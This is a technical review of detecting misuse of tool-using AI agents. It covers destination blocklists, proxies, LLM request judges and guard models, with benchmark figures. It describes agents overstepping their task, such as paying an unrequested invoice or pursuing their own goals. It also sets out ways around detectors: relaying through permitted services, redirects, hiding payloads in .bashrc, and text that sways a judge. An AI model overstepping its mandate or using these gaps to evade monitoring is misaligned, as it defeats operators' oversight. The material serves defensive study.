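# Detecting misuse of tool-using AI agents: blocklists, request judges and session-history rules

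## What a misuse detector watches, and what counts as misuse

Misuse detection for AI agents means working out from an agent's actions whether a person is directing it to a harmful or unauthorised end. These agents are language models that can fetch web pages, read files, send messages and move money. A harmful task may take several such actions, most of which look ordinary on their own; this is called a multi-stage attack. In a decomposition attack, the user breaks a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. Fairly simple ways to detect misuse include checking where each tool call goes, asking another language model to judge each request, and applying fixed rules that take earlier actions into account.

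### The agent loop

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and writes either an answer or one or more tool calls, each of which names a function and gives its arguments. The software around the model runs the function, appends the result to the conversation, and starts the next step. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the agent's context at step *t* as

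$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the *A*s are the agent's past actions and the *O*s are the results that came back. The next action is a sample from the model given $H_t$. The loop stops when the model writes no tool call, and starts again when the user sends another message.

Suppose an office manager types "pay the plumber's invoice from last week". The agent searches the firm's mailbox, opens the attached invoice, finds an amount of £480 and an account number, calls the payment function with those two values, and reports that the bill is paid. The agent has made three tool calls in one session, which is one continuous run of an agent for one user. The ordered record of the messages, calls and results is the trace, and nearly every detector analyzes it.

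### Three sources of the same bad call

Suppose now that the £480 was wrongly sent to an account the firm had never paid before. The manager may have forged the invoice to take the firm's money, which is misuse. Or a stranger may have emailed the firm an instruction, aimed at any agent that reads it, to use new bank details for the plumber. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent ends up serving that person instead of its user. Or nobody meant any harm, and the agent found another supplier's overdue notice in the mailbox and paid that too without being asked. The payment call could be identical in all three cases.

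Published lists of threats tend to cover only some of these cases. Snowflake, a data-platform company, divides dangerous agent activity into user-directed misuse and "agent overreach". Its examples include a malicious insider who directs an agent to skip required approvals and transfer sensitive files, and a support agent that puts restricted financial data into a reply to someone with no right to see it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated check on the coding agent's actions, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an injection redirects it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The list leaves out the malicious user because the check treats the user's wishes as the standard for what the agent may do.

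US government documents make similar distinctions. NIST, the federal standards institute, calls injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) distinguishes harm caused by adversarial data from harm caused by uncompromised models pursuing misaligned objectives.

An investigator needs more than the call to tell the sources apart. *AgentSentry* (2026) notes, in the context of injection, that the same action may continue the user's request or result from outside content, so screening the content alone cannot determine which happened. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a different system despite the similar name, gives its reviewing model the user's original prompt, the pending call, and the provenance of each argument (which tool produced the value), with an excerpt from that tool's output. In the plumber's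 case, provenance would show whether the account number came from the invoice, another email, or the manager's own message.

He and colleagues test what caused each proposed call by running the agent again on a version of the tool results that keeps the facts but removes as much commanding force as possible. If the call disappears or changes substantially, they attribute it to the tool results and flag it. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) instead works backwards from a finished trace. In one of its cases, the user asked for the latest email about a project, and the agent sent private address data to an outsider. The attribution scores pointed to the body of the email, and within it to the planted instruction, even though the user's request had set a clear boundary.

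All of this helps determine whether the user asked for the action, and in misuse the user did. The manager with the forged invoice would probably pass He and colleagues' test, since his own request drives the payment and the call would still occur in the second run. Most of the evidence against him is outside the trace: whether anyone ordered the work, which account the firm has on file for the plumber, and whether he may approve payments at all.

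In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test systems by attacking them. The detector at first found potentially risky activity for every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took account of what each tester had permission to do. The same activity by people without that permission would have been misuse. The trial is evidence that such context removes false alarms, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the detector would miss, because Snowflake reports no real misuse in that group.

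What counts as misuse also depends on the user's wording. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10 for severity and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This is a sensible way to measure overreach, but it leaves out deliberate misuse.

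Much of the research on detectors tests them against prompt injection, which limits what the results can show about misuse. In the typical set-up, which *ToolHazard* (2026) describes, the user's query is benign and the attacker can alter only outside content such as emails, documents and database records. He et al. restrict the attacker in the same way. A detector that judges a tool call by its effect should work about as well whether the user or an outside attacker wanted the call. But a detector that searches tool results for planted instructions, or checks each call against the user's request, will find little when the user is the attacker.

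Direct evidence shows that performance can fail to transfer, though in the opposite direction. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested one language-model monitor on both kinds of attack. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a harmful trace above a benign one, was 0.960 on decomposition attacks and 0.521 on injection, where 0.5 is random guessing.

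### Four choices that define a detector

For their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view (the part of the trace it receives), its cadence (when it runs) and its scoring function. In their formal model, a score above the threshold leads to a block. In real deployments, a flag may instead lead to a log entry or a question to a person, so the response is a fourth design choice.

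| Method | View | Cadence | Score | Usual response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination blocklist | The host, address or recipient in one call | Every outgoing call | On the list or not | Block |
| Request judge | One request or tool call | Every request or call | A language model's rating or yes/no verdict | Log, ask or block |
| Session-history rule | The current call and recorded earlier events in the session | Every call the rule covers | Condition met or not | Ask or block |

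A session monitor uses much the same information as a session-history rule, but it scores that information with a trained classifier or a language model instead of checking a fixed condition.

Giving a detector more of the session to read does not always make it better. Anthropic's Claude Code classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tool results. This prevents the agent's prose from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision and keeps text planted in tool results from reaching it. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. When Anthropic put the stripped text back, the classifier performed worse on a small set of 52 overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions,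 but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

A detector's response to a suspicious action matters as much as the score it assigns. Logging the action doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't stop the action either. Asking a person for approval works only if they read the question, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt that the researchers had swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. Asking has a more basic problem in cases of misuse, because the person who sees the prompt is the attacker. A question about the forged invoice therefore has to go to someone other than the manager.

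A session can continue after a call is blocked. In Claude Code, the agent receives a denial with a reason and may try another route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in all, a human takes over. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user says. But a user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so this restriction is better at protecting people from accidents than at protecting an organisation from its own staff.

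### Who can run a detector, and what each can see

The model provider receives every prompt and returns every response. It also receives tool results, because they go back to the model as input, and it can compare traffic from many customers. It generally cannot tell what a tool call did inside a customer's systems, or whether the user had authority to make it.

Retention rules also limit what a detector can see. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, according to its API documentation. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safeguards that already worked under this arrangement evaluate each interaction individually. An agent often resends the whole conversation at each step, so one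 interaction can contain most of a session, and these safeguards mainly miss links between sessions.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated checks to look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, required 30 days' data retention for business customers of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later moved to soften that rule.

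The organisation that deploys the agent can best judge a single session, because it can record the complete trace, match it against the logs of its own systems, and look up who the user is and what that user's job allows. It can't see what the same attacker does through another organisation's agent. Snowflake runs its detector on about 18,000 internal traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. Reviewers can manage that number, but a low flag rate doesn't show how much misuse the detector missed.

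A network operator sees much less. Unless the operator runs a proxy that decrypts traffic, encryption hides the content of most of it and leaves only the destination, timing and volume visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) treats even these as a privacy risk for people who use agents. When the model provider's servers contact a remote tool directly, the call never crosses the organisation's network, and the operator sees only a connection to the provider.

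### Recall, false positives and precision

A detector might review ten sessions, four harmful and six benign, and flag two of the harmful ones and one of the benign ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign cases it flags, is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 2 out of 3, or about 67%. Precision falls as misuse gets rarer. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that a judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 60% if 8.1% of cases were harmful.

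The "cases" here are sessions. Many published figures count calls, and the two can differ enormously. If a detector wrongly flags each benign call with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a benign session of *n* calls receives at least one false flag with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which gives this formula, evaluated its detector on traces averaging about 15 calls. At that length, a false-positive rate of 1% per call becomes 14% per session.

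A detector's false flags tend to cluster in the same sessions, as Raghav (2026) found in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. He trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to predict when an agent, under pressure from another agent, was about to reveal a secret. He set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of benign calls. Sessions in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. At that length, independent errors would have led to at least one flag in about 69% of sessions, but because the flags clustered, the actual figure was 59%. When he raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of these sessions got a flag, the share of leaking calls that the classifier caught fell from 82% to 21%.

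Whether a false-positive rate is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% per call for its Claude Code classifier on 10,000 real calls by its own employees. If those errors were independent, a session with 100 checked calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block. That would be too often if each block ended the session, but in Claude Code the agent usually has to retry only once.

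## Destination blocklists

A destination blocklist is a list of hosts, addresses or recipients that an agent's calls may not reach. An allowlist permits only the destinations it lists. Both check only where a call goes. A firm worried about leaks to a competitor could block every email to the competitor's domain, and the block would hold however a user phrased the request.

### From tool call to verdict

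Suppose an agent tries to download a price list from Files.Example.com. The software that checks the call has to find the destination, put it in a standard form, look up its address, compare it with the blocklist, handle any redirect, and decide whether to allow the call. Systems differ in the order of these steps.

The destination of a web-fetch call is easy to find because the URL contains the host name. In an email call, the destination is the recipient, and in a payment call, it is the account number. Destinations are harder to find in shell commands because a script can contact hosts that don't appear on the command line. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends applying the same controls to browsing, email, messaging and shell commands, but notes that only some agents have even basic network filtering.

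The next step is normalisation, because the same host name can appear in several forms. A list that contains files.example.com should also match Files.Example.com. *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for personal AI assistants, uses a standard URL parser to make the case uniform and rejects URLs that contain login details. List entries can also be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a numerical address on the deny list has two possible readings, Claude Code blocks both, while an entry on the allow list never permits more than the user wrote.

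*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence of how much normalisation matters, though for shell commands rather than hosts. Yang tested a set of rules that check an agent's actions before they run. Without the step that rewrites disguised commands in plain form, the rules missed 15.7% of dangerous actions, up from 6.4%.

Software looks up a host name in the domain name system to get one or more numerical addresses. Whoever controls a name can point it at any address, including one inside the organisation's own network. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs agents in small virtual machines, therefore looks up each name once and refuses private addresses, along with the addresses that cloud machines use to fetch their own settings. It then connects to the address it checked, because a second lookup could return a different one.

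*Sandlock* (2026) looks up the addresses of its permitted names when the sandbox (the closed environment for the agent's code) starts and keeps them for the whole run, so a long session could lose contact with a service whose address changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, requires rules based on names because outside services change their addresses too often for a list of addresses to work.

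Matching a destination against the list is simple when every entry is an exact name. Wildcards save work but admit hosts that nobody has reviewed. Tracekit Box lets one entry cover all of a host's subdomains. Sandlock has no wildcards, so that every entry corresponds to a destination it can check. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses an ordered list of allow and deny rules, then ready-made sets for common software registries, and denies everything else.

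A permitted host may redirect the agent to another address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that checking only the first domain can miss the final destination. The software has to treat each redirect as a new call and go back to the normalisation step.

Finally, the system allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. Avalon-M1's proxy returns an error that gives the reason, so the agent's tool fails at once instead of hanging. It has an audit mode that lets everything through and logs what the rules would have blocked. Tracekit Box asks a person about unlisted hosts, with at most 16 questions waiting and 30 new ones a minute for each virtual machine.

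### Inside the agent's process or at a proxy

A check can run inside the agent's own process. enclawed does this by replacing the function that the program uses to fetch web pages and intercepting lower-level connections. It gives each extension its own list of declared hosts and records any attempt to reach another host. Such a check can read the whole call before encryption, including an email's recipient or a payment's account number. But it shares a process with the code it is supposed to control, and a separate program that the agent starts may not go through it. For the strictest settings, enclawed's documentation requires additional controls in the operating system's kernel.

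A network proxy is a separate program that outgoing traffic has to pass through. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for software-engineering agents, has the operating system block all connections except those to the proxy and those that stay on the same machine. The operating system alone has only an address and a port number for each connection, so it can hardly distinguish installing a package from sending data to an attacker. The proxy recovers the domain, the URL, the method (whether the request fetches or submits something) and the body, and a language model can then judge the request from these details.

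A proxy has to decrypt traffic to read more than the host name. The proxies in Claude Code and Docker's agent sandboxes don't do this by default. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how engineers enabled decryption by installing their own certificate authority in each sandbox, so that programs there would accept the proxy as a legitimate endpoint. The proxy can then read everything the agent sends, which makes the proxy itself a sensitive system.

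*ceLLMate* (2025) checks individual web requests inside a browser session reserved for the agent. Website developers supply a map from each request to the action it performs, so a policy could let an agent view a shopping basket but not check out. This gives finer control than allowing or blocking the whole site, but someone has to write a map for each one.

A proxy also misses traffic that takes another route. Claude Code's network list applies to shell commands, while its built-in web-fetch tool runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy for testing coding agents. The proxy cannot control tools hosted by the model provider, such as web search, so those tools are off by default. An organisation that needs to control email recipients and shell scripts will probably need checks in both places.

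### What an allowlist costs

A blocklist lets an agent contact any host that nobody has listed yet. An allowlist prevents this, but it also blocks harmless hosts that its author didn't think of.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often that happens. The researchers ran twelve combinations of model and agent software on 89 coding tasks under a fixed allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. The reference solutions to 36 of the tasks needed the network. Those solutions used 30 domains in total, and the researchers deliberately left 21 of them off the list to avoid tailoring it to the tasks.

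The network restriction alone made only one task impossible. In the other cases an equivalent file was available from a permitted host, so an agent that couldn't get a statistics package from its usual source could get it from another registry. Still, the allowlist blocked at least one connection in 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records, or about a quarter.

Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16% to 167%. These figures overstate the effect of an allowlist, because the same configuration also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges. The study doesn't separate the three effects.

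Coding is a fairly easy case for an allowlist, since most of what a programmer downloads comes from a few large registries. But no one can list in advance every site an agent will need to compare hotel prices or check a news story. OpenAI argues that strict lists of trusted sites would cause frequent false alarms with such agents, and that people would learn to click through the warnings without thinking.

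OpenAI checks the exact URL instead of the domain. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records URLs that are already public. The agent can open these automatically. For any other URL, the system prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The idea is that a URL that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The check protects users from leaks they don't know about, but it does much less to stop a user who wants to send the data out and can click past the warning.

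Claude Code has the same problem in its normal mode, where it prompts the user for approval before a shell command contacts a new host. An administrator can instead lock the list of allowed hosts, and the proxy then blocks all others without prompting. A dishonest employee then cannot approve his own request, although commands he types himself usually still run outside the sandbox.

### Why organisations use lists anyway

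Lists are fast to check. Yang compared 50 handwritten patterns for dangerous actions with a language model that judged the same actions. The patterns took a median of 0.05 milliseconds per action and the model took 1,345, including the trip to the provider's servers. A destination check that has to look up an address would take longer than the patterns did, but it would still barely slow down an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

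Blocklists are predictable. The same list and destination always produce the same verdict, and an administrator can explain it by pointing to an entry. A user can't change the verdict by claiming to be a security tester or calling the transfer urgent, because the user's explanation isn't an input to the check.

The records are also easy to use. Tracekit Box records a decision for every connection, whether or not the host is on its list, and the proxy service in the Beam report attributes each logged request to a particular sandbox. If investigators learn in June that a host was malicious in May, they can search the May records for agents that contacted it, which can reveal misuse that the list missed.

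### What a destination check misses

The most obvious failure of a blocklist is that it misses destinations that haven't been added yet. A school might block every gaming site it knows about, but a site that opened this morning would get through. Yang's 50 patterns, which covered commands as well as destinations, showed this weakness in a test. They flagged no benign actions but missed 88.4% of those they should have blocked. A longer list would do better, but somebody would still have to discover each new host before it could be added. By default, AgentTrust itself allows an action when no rule matches and no risky pattern appears, although an operator can choose to send such actions for review.

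Domain rules also fail when one site hosts both acceptable and unacceptable material. A file-hosting site, for example, may hold a company's brochures on one page and pirated films on another. Docker's documentation warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com admits everything on it, including user uploads, and that an agent could send data out through the same domain. Avalon-M1 gives an example from coding tests, where the public service that supplies Go packages also serves later versions of the project the agent is supposed to fix, so an agent might download the finished repair from a permitted host. A rule on the URL's path can separate some of these cases, but only if the proxy can read the path and the acceptable and unacceptable material have different paths.

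Some permitted services relay traffic to other sites, so an agent can use them to reach a blocked destination. If a translation website fetches a foreign news page for the agent, the organisation's proxy records only a visit to the translation website. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) found that some AI assistants that can fetch web pages can also relay an attacker's traffic, which lets it blend in with traffic that companies commonly permit. Blocking all such services would prevent this, but it would also block tools that many employees need for their work.

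Harm can also occur within a permitted destination. In one test from *SPIDES* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, a site had a private field for a recovery email address and a public field for the user's biography. An agent that copied the address into the biography would publish it without contacting a second site. Another task in the same test required the agent to take a loudspeaker's discounted price from one site and compare it with the regular price on another. A rule that requires approval whenever data moves between sites would interrupt this harmless comparison but allow the disclosure.

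A destination check would also miss the forged plumber's invoice, because the agent sends the payment request to the firm's own bank, which any sensible allowlist would permit. A list of approved supplier accounts would block the payment to the new account number, but it would also block the first payment to every honest new supplier. A more selective rule could check where the account number came from, but that would require looking at earlier events in the session.

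Finally, some harmful actions have no outbound destination, so even a perfect blocklist would not stop them. For example, an agent can delete a shared folder without contacting anyone outside the organisation. File operations and changes to system settings make up a third of Yang's main benchmark, and many of these actions take place on one machine.

### How made-up domains raised a score

Yang's results also show how easily a blocklist can fit the test that measures it. AgentTrust has 170 production rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send for review. Yang wrote a benchmark of 300 scenarios and labelled each with the correct verdict. Some scenarios use invented hosts with names such as evil.com and attacker.com, and four optional rules match those names. AgentTrust gave the correct verdict in 95.0% of scenarios with the production rules alone and in 97.0% with the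 optional rules added.

The difference is six scenarios out of 300. Yang keeps the four rules in a separate file, never loads them in production, and treats 95.0% as the main result. This is right because the rules match the benchmark's own naming patterns for malicious destinations. Real attackers can choose names that don't fit those patterns, and Yang expects a real deployment to use regularly updated feeds of malicious hosts instead.

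Real domains wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If a benchmark takes its harmful hosts from a public feed and the blocklist loads the same feed, the list will catch nearly all of them. That result would show that the software can match names, but not how many of next month's malicious hosts the list will contain.

Even the production rules were partly written in response to their test scenarios. Yang wrote a further 630 scenarios after freezing an earlier version of the rules. Whenever one exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. AgentTrust then scored 96.7%, which Yang does not present as performance on unseen cases. A fair test of a blocklist would use destinations that came into use after the list's last update.

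### What a destination can show about intent

A match shows that an agent tried to reach a listed destination, but not whether the user, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake caused the attempt. Some entries are more informative than others. If a host's only known use is collecting stolen passwords, an attempt to send data there is strong evidence that something is wrong, whatever the cause.

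Repeated attempts to reach a blocked destination are weaker evidence of malice than they seem. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, trials that ran into the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked connections each, although the agents were only trying to finish their assigned coding tasks. An alert that treated ten blocked calls as a sign of malice would have wrongly flagged many of them.

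A call that passes the check is even less informative. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a proxy permits access to a destination as a whole, though a task requires particular operations there. An agent with access to a code-hosting site can use it to install a library or to read a published answer to its test, and the host name is the same either way.

A list can still prevent harm when nobody knows the user's intent. If the firm permits payments only to accounts it has verified, the agent can't pay the £480 to the account on the forged invoice, whether the manager forged it himself or was deceived by someone else.

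## Language-model judges of single requests

A destination list treats downloads from a host and uploads to it the same way. A request judge can distinguish them because its input includes the request itself, but it doesn't have access to the rest of the session.

### From written policy to action

In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues define a judge as a function

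$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

where $X_n$ is the set of *n* items to judge, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples), $P_\theta$ is the language model and $R$ is its output. A misuse detector usually has *n* = 1, so it rates one item without comparing it with others. A builder who takes an existing model off the shelf can't change $P_\theta$, so most of the design goes into $C$.

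GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs a language-model judge in front of public-service chatbots, which Le, Goh and Tang (2026) describe in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. The judge's written policy first tells the model to ignore any fictional, academic or historical framing and find the core request. The policy permits "restore the previous version" as a workflow instruction, however commanding the tone, and a request for the history of cyber warfare as general knowledge. It flags a request to explain how phishing works but permits a request to explain how to identify phishing emails, because the wording of the second suggests a defensive purpose.

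The model has to fill in a fixed form, giving a draft category and a level of harm, then a short critique of its draft, and finally a verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Ordinary software converts the verdict and confidence into a score: 0.0 for a confident "safe", 0.4 for a hesitant "safe", 0.6 for a hesitant "attack" and 1.0 for a confident "attack". The operator flags every request that scores above a threshold. At 0.5, the operator flags every request the model judges an attack. At 0.7, the operator no longer flags hesitant "attack" verdicts, which reduces false alarms but may reduce recall.

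The GovTech judge reads each user message together with any earlier turns, so it judges a single request only when the message is the first in the conversation. Other judges read a tool call with its arguments, or a tool result. Some products combine several detectors. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as combining a detector for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), a check of the agent's actions against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. In misuse, a harmful purpose is most likely to be stated in the user's request, and the harm occurs in the tool call. Tool results matter more for detecting injection.

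The last design choice is how the system responds to a flag. *OSGuard* (2026) presents a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unrelated" or "unsafe", the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tells the agent to refuse if the user's request is itself harmful, and otherwise to revise the call, which the guard then checks again. Such feedback helps agents complete honest tasks after a flag, but it can also show a malicious user what the judge objected to.

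### Prompted models and guard models

A prompted general model receives its policy as text each time it judges something, so an operator can change the policy by editing that text. Developers of a guard model instead train it on labelled examples from a fixed list of harms. Qwen3Guard, for example, labels prompts and responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. The two categories overlap, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a specialised safety model that takes a policy written by the developer using it.

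Guard models for agents often return more than one label. The model in *StepGuard* (2026) gives a safe or unsafe verdict, and separately reports whether a source of risk is present and what type it is. An email with a planted instruction is a source of risk, but if the agent recognises and ignores the instruction, its next action may be safe. A detector that merged the two labels would raise a false alarm in that case.

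Le and colleagues compared both kinds of model on 770 benign messages, hand-picked from real chatbot traffic, and 159 attacks they generated automatically. Qwen3Guard caught 54% of the attacks with a precision of 54%, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 74% with a precision of 89%. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the small general model that GovTech uses in production, caught 87% with a precision of 82%, or about 30 false alarms on the 770 benign messages. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the same team wrote the prompt and assembled the test, and they chose a version of Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion parameters.

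Guard models can perform much worse when they judge a different kind of input. Joos and Pradel tested Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, as an alternative to their own system, *AgentBouncer*. When it read only the opening prompt of each coding task, it blocked none of the benign tasks but let 84% of attacks succeed. When it read every tool call along with that prompt, it refused 72% of the benign calls, especially those that wrote files or ran scripts, and the agent completed only about 1% of its tasks. A list of harms written for conversations probably helps little in judging a script that edits source code.

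### What a judge adds to a list

AgentBouncer intercepts the operations that an agent's tools request from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program, and handles web requests through the proxy described in the previous section. An average coding task without an attack produces about 28,000 such operations. AgentBouncer allows 97% of them because they match a list of 60 permitted patterns, and it reuses earlier verdicts for nearly all the rest, which leaves about eight per task for the language model to judge.

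For each of those eight, the model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the operation itself, which for a web request includes the full address and body. It does not receive tool results or earlier calls.

The judge then weighs how necessary the operation is against how safe it is. It denies an unsafe operation even if the task seems to need it, and allows a safe one that the task clearly needs. In other cases, the less necessary an operation looks, the surer the judge has to be that it is safe. For example, the judge should allow the agent to add a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that runs whenever a terminal opens, if the user asked for a change to the terminal's settings, but not if the user asked for an update to a project's README file.

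In one test, a hidden program read a configuration file and tried to upload it to a host whose name suggested routine telemetry. The researchers delivered this attack in four ways. The judge allowed the read in three, since reading a configuration file is harmless by itself, but it refused the upload in all four because workspace content was going to an unrelated host. A blocklist would have stopped the upload only if it already included the host's name.

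The request's address and body seem to matter a great deal. AgentSentinel, a competing monitor that used the same language model in this experiment, received neither. It judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in 2 of 100. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the missing information may not explain the whole gap.

Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks, combining each of 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent: an instruction planted in the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and a poisoned code repository. They measured the effect on legitimate work with 85 coding tasks that contained no attack.

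| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Benign tool calls that the defence made fail | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | n/a | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec (static rules) | 28.8% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 on every tool call | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer without its language model | 0% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 0.25% | 72.9% |

AgentSpec's result overstates how well static rules work, because its rules encode patterns from the dataset that supplied the attacks. Even so, 89% of the malicious-tool attacks succeeded because those calls looked ordinary. AgentSpec stopped most of the planted scripts by banning all Python execution, which also prevented the agent from testing its own code.

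Without the language model, the system denied everything outside its 60 permitted patterns, so no attack succeeded, but the agent couldn't save its own edits either. In this experiment, the judge was useful mainly because it allowed legitimate requests that the patterns didn't cover.

AgentBouncer still let 36 attacks succeed. In one category, 5 of 20 attempts to write malicious code into .bashrc worked. The judge received the file's name but not the text being written to it, so it couldn't distinguish a harmful line from an ordinary one. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the judge that text. Most of the other successes were partial steps, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without using it further.

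These results don't measure misuse, because the experiment assumes that whoever wrote the task is honest. Attacks that put text into the task description succeeded 14% of the time, twice as often as other attacks, though mostly in cases where the harm was unclear. A dishonest employee could describe an upload as a routine backup to a new supplier. AgentBouncer might still refuse it as unsafe, but the published figures don't show how often.

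### A judge against four text patterns

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a language-model judge to simple rules on 500 attacks and 500 benign messages. The messages pass between agents planning a trip, so the test does not cover the agents' tool calls. Almost every conversation contains only one message.

The rules were four text patterns that matched phrases such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. The judge was Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model running on a laptop. It scored each message from 0 to 1 for five kinds of attack, and the software flagged the message if the score reached 0.70 for prompt injection or 0.50 for any other kind. Gemma alone had a recall of 0.838 at a false-positive rate of 0.114, while the rules alone had a recall of 0.260 at a false-positive rate of 0.100.

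Gosmar and Dahl caution that the corpus accounts for part of this gap. Their difficulty levels largely reflect whether an attack contains the phrases that the rules match, and they had the tool-abuse messages written so that the rules would miss them. They also deliberately put matching phrases into benign messages, which produced all 50 of the rules' false alarms. On the 180 easy attacks, the rules caught 130 and Gemma caught all 180. On the 320 medium and hard attacks, the rules caught none and Gemma caught 239. Gemma's score on these harder attacks is good evidence of its ability, but the rules' score is weak evidence of how well rules work.

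There are two more reasons to be careful with the recall figure. Another language model, Grok 4.7, wrote all the messages, and Gosmar and Dahl warn that such text may be easier for a language model to classify than attacks written by people. Also, 100 of the 500 attacks are hallucinations (false or unsupported statements, and prompts that invite them), which have little to do with misuse. Without them, Gemma's recall would be 88% and the rules' recall would be 33%.

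When the rules were added to Gemma so that either could raise a flag, they caught no attacks that Gemma had missed and added 27 false alarms. With help from a check on repeated messages, the rules caught 59 more attacks when added to Qwen3 8B, a more cautious model, but also added 47 false alarms.

Gemma was also much better at detecting attacks than at classifying them. It flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only 8 of them in the right category. Operators would need more reliable labels to match their response to the type of attack, such as revoking a password after one kind and quarantining an agent after another.

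### How much depends on the model and the prompt

At the same thresholds, Qwen3 caught 43% of the attacks and Gemma caught 84%. Most of this gap came from how the two models use the scale rather than from a difference in ability. Gosmar and Dahl chose a lower threshold for Qwen3 on half of the messages and tested it on the other half, where its recall rose from 40% to 69% while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma remained ahead, but an operator who swaps one model for another without resetting the threshold could needlessly lose half the detections.

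A judge's performance also depends on its prompt. Le and colleagues compared their form, which asks for intermediate judgments and self-critique, with OpenAI's published jailbreak-detection prompt, which asks directly for a verdict and a confidence score. Their form had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on every model they tried. Having the model do extra hidden reasoning before it answered lowered the score in every case.

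GPT-5.1 was the best single judge in the main comparison, but its F1 of 0.87 was only slightly above the 0.84 of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. GPT-5.1 raised about three false alarms on the 770 benign messages, compared with thirty for the smaller model, but it missed more attacks. In a separate comparison, combining judges helped a little when the group was well chosen. The best group of three scored 0.901 and the best single judge scored 0.880, while every group of four scored lower than the best group of three drawn from it.

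### When the judged text influences the judge

A judge receives its policy and the item as one stream of text, so words in the item can change how the model applies the policy. Al Masoud and colleagues found enough work on this weakness to give attacks on judges a separate category in their survey.

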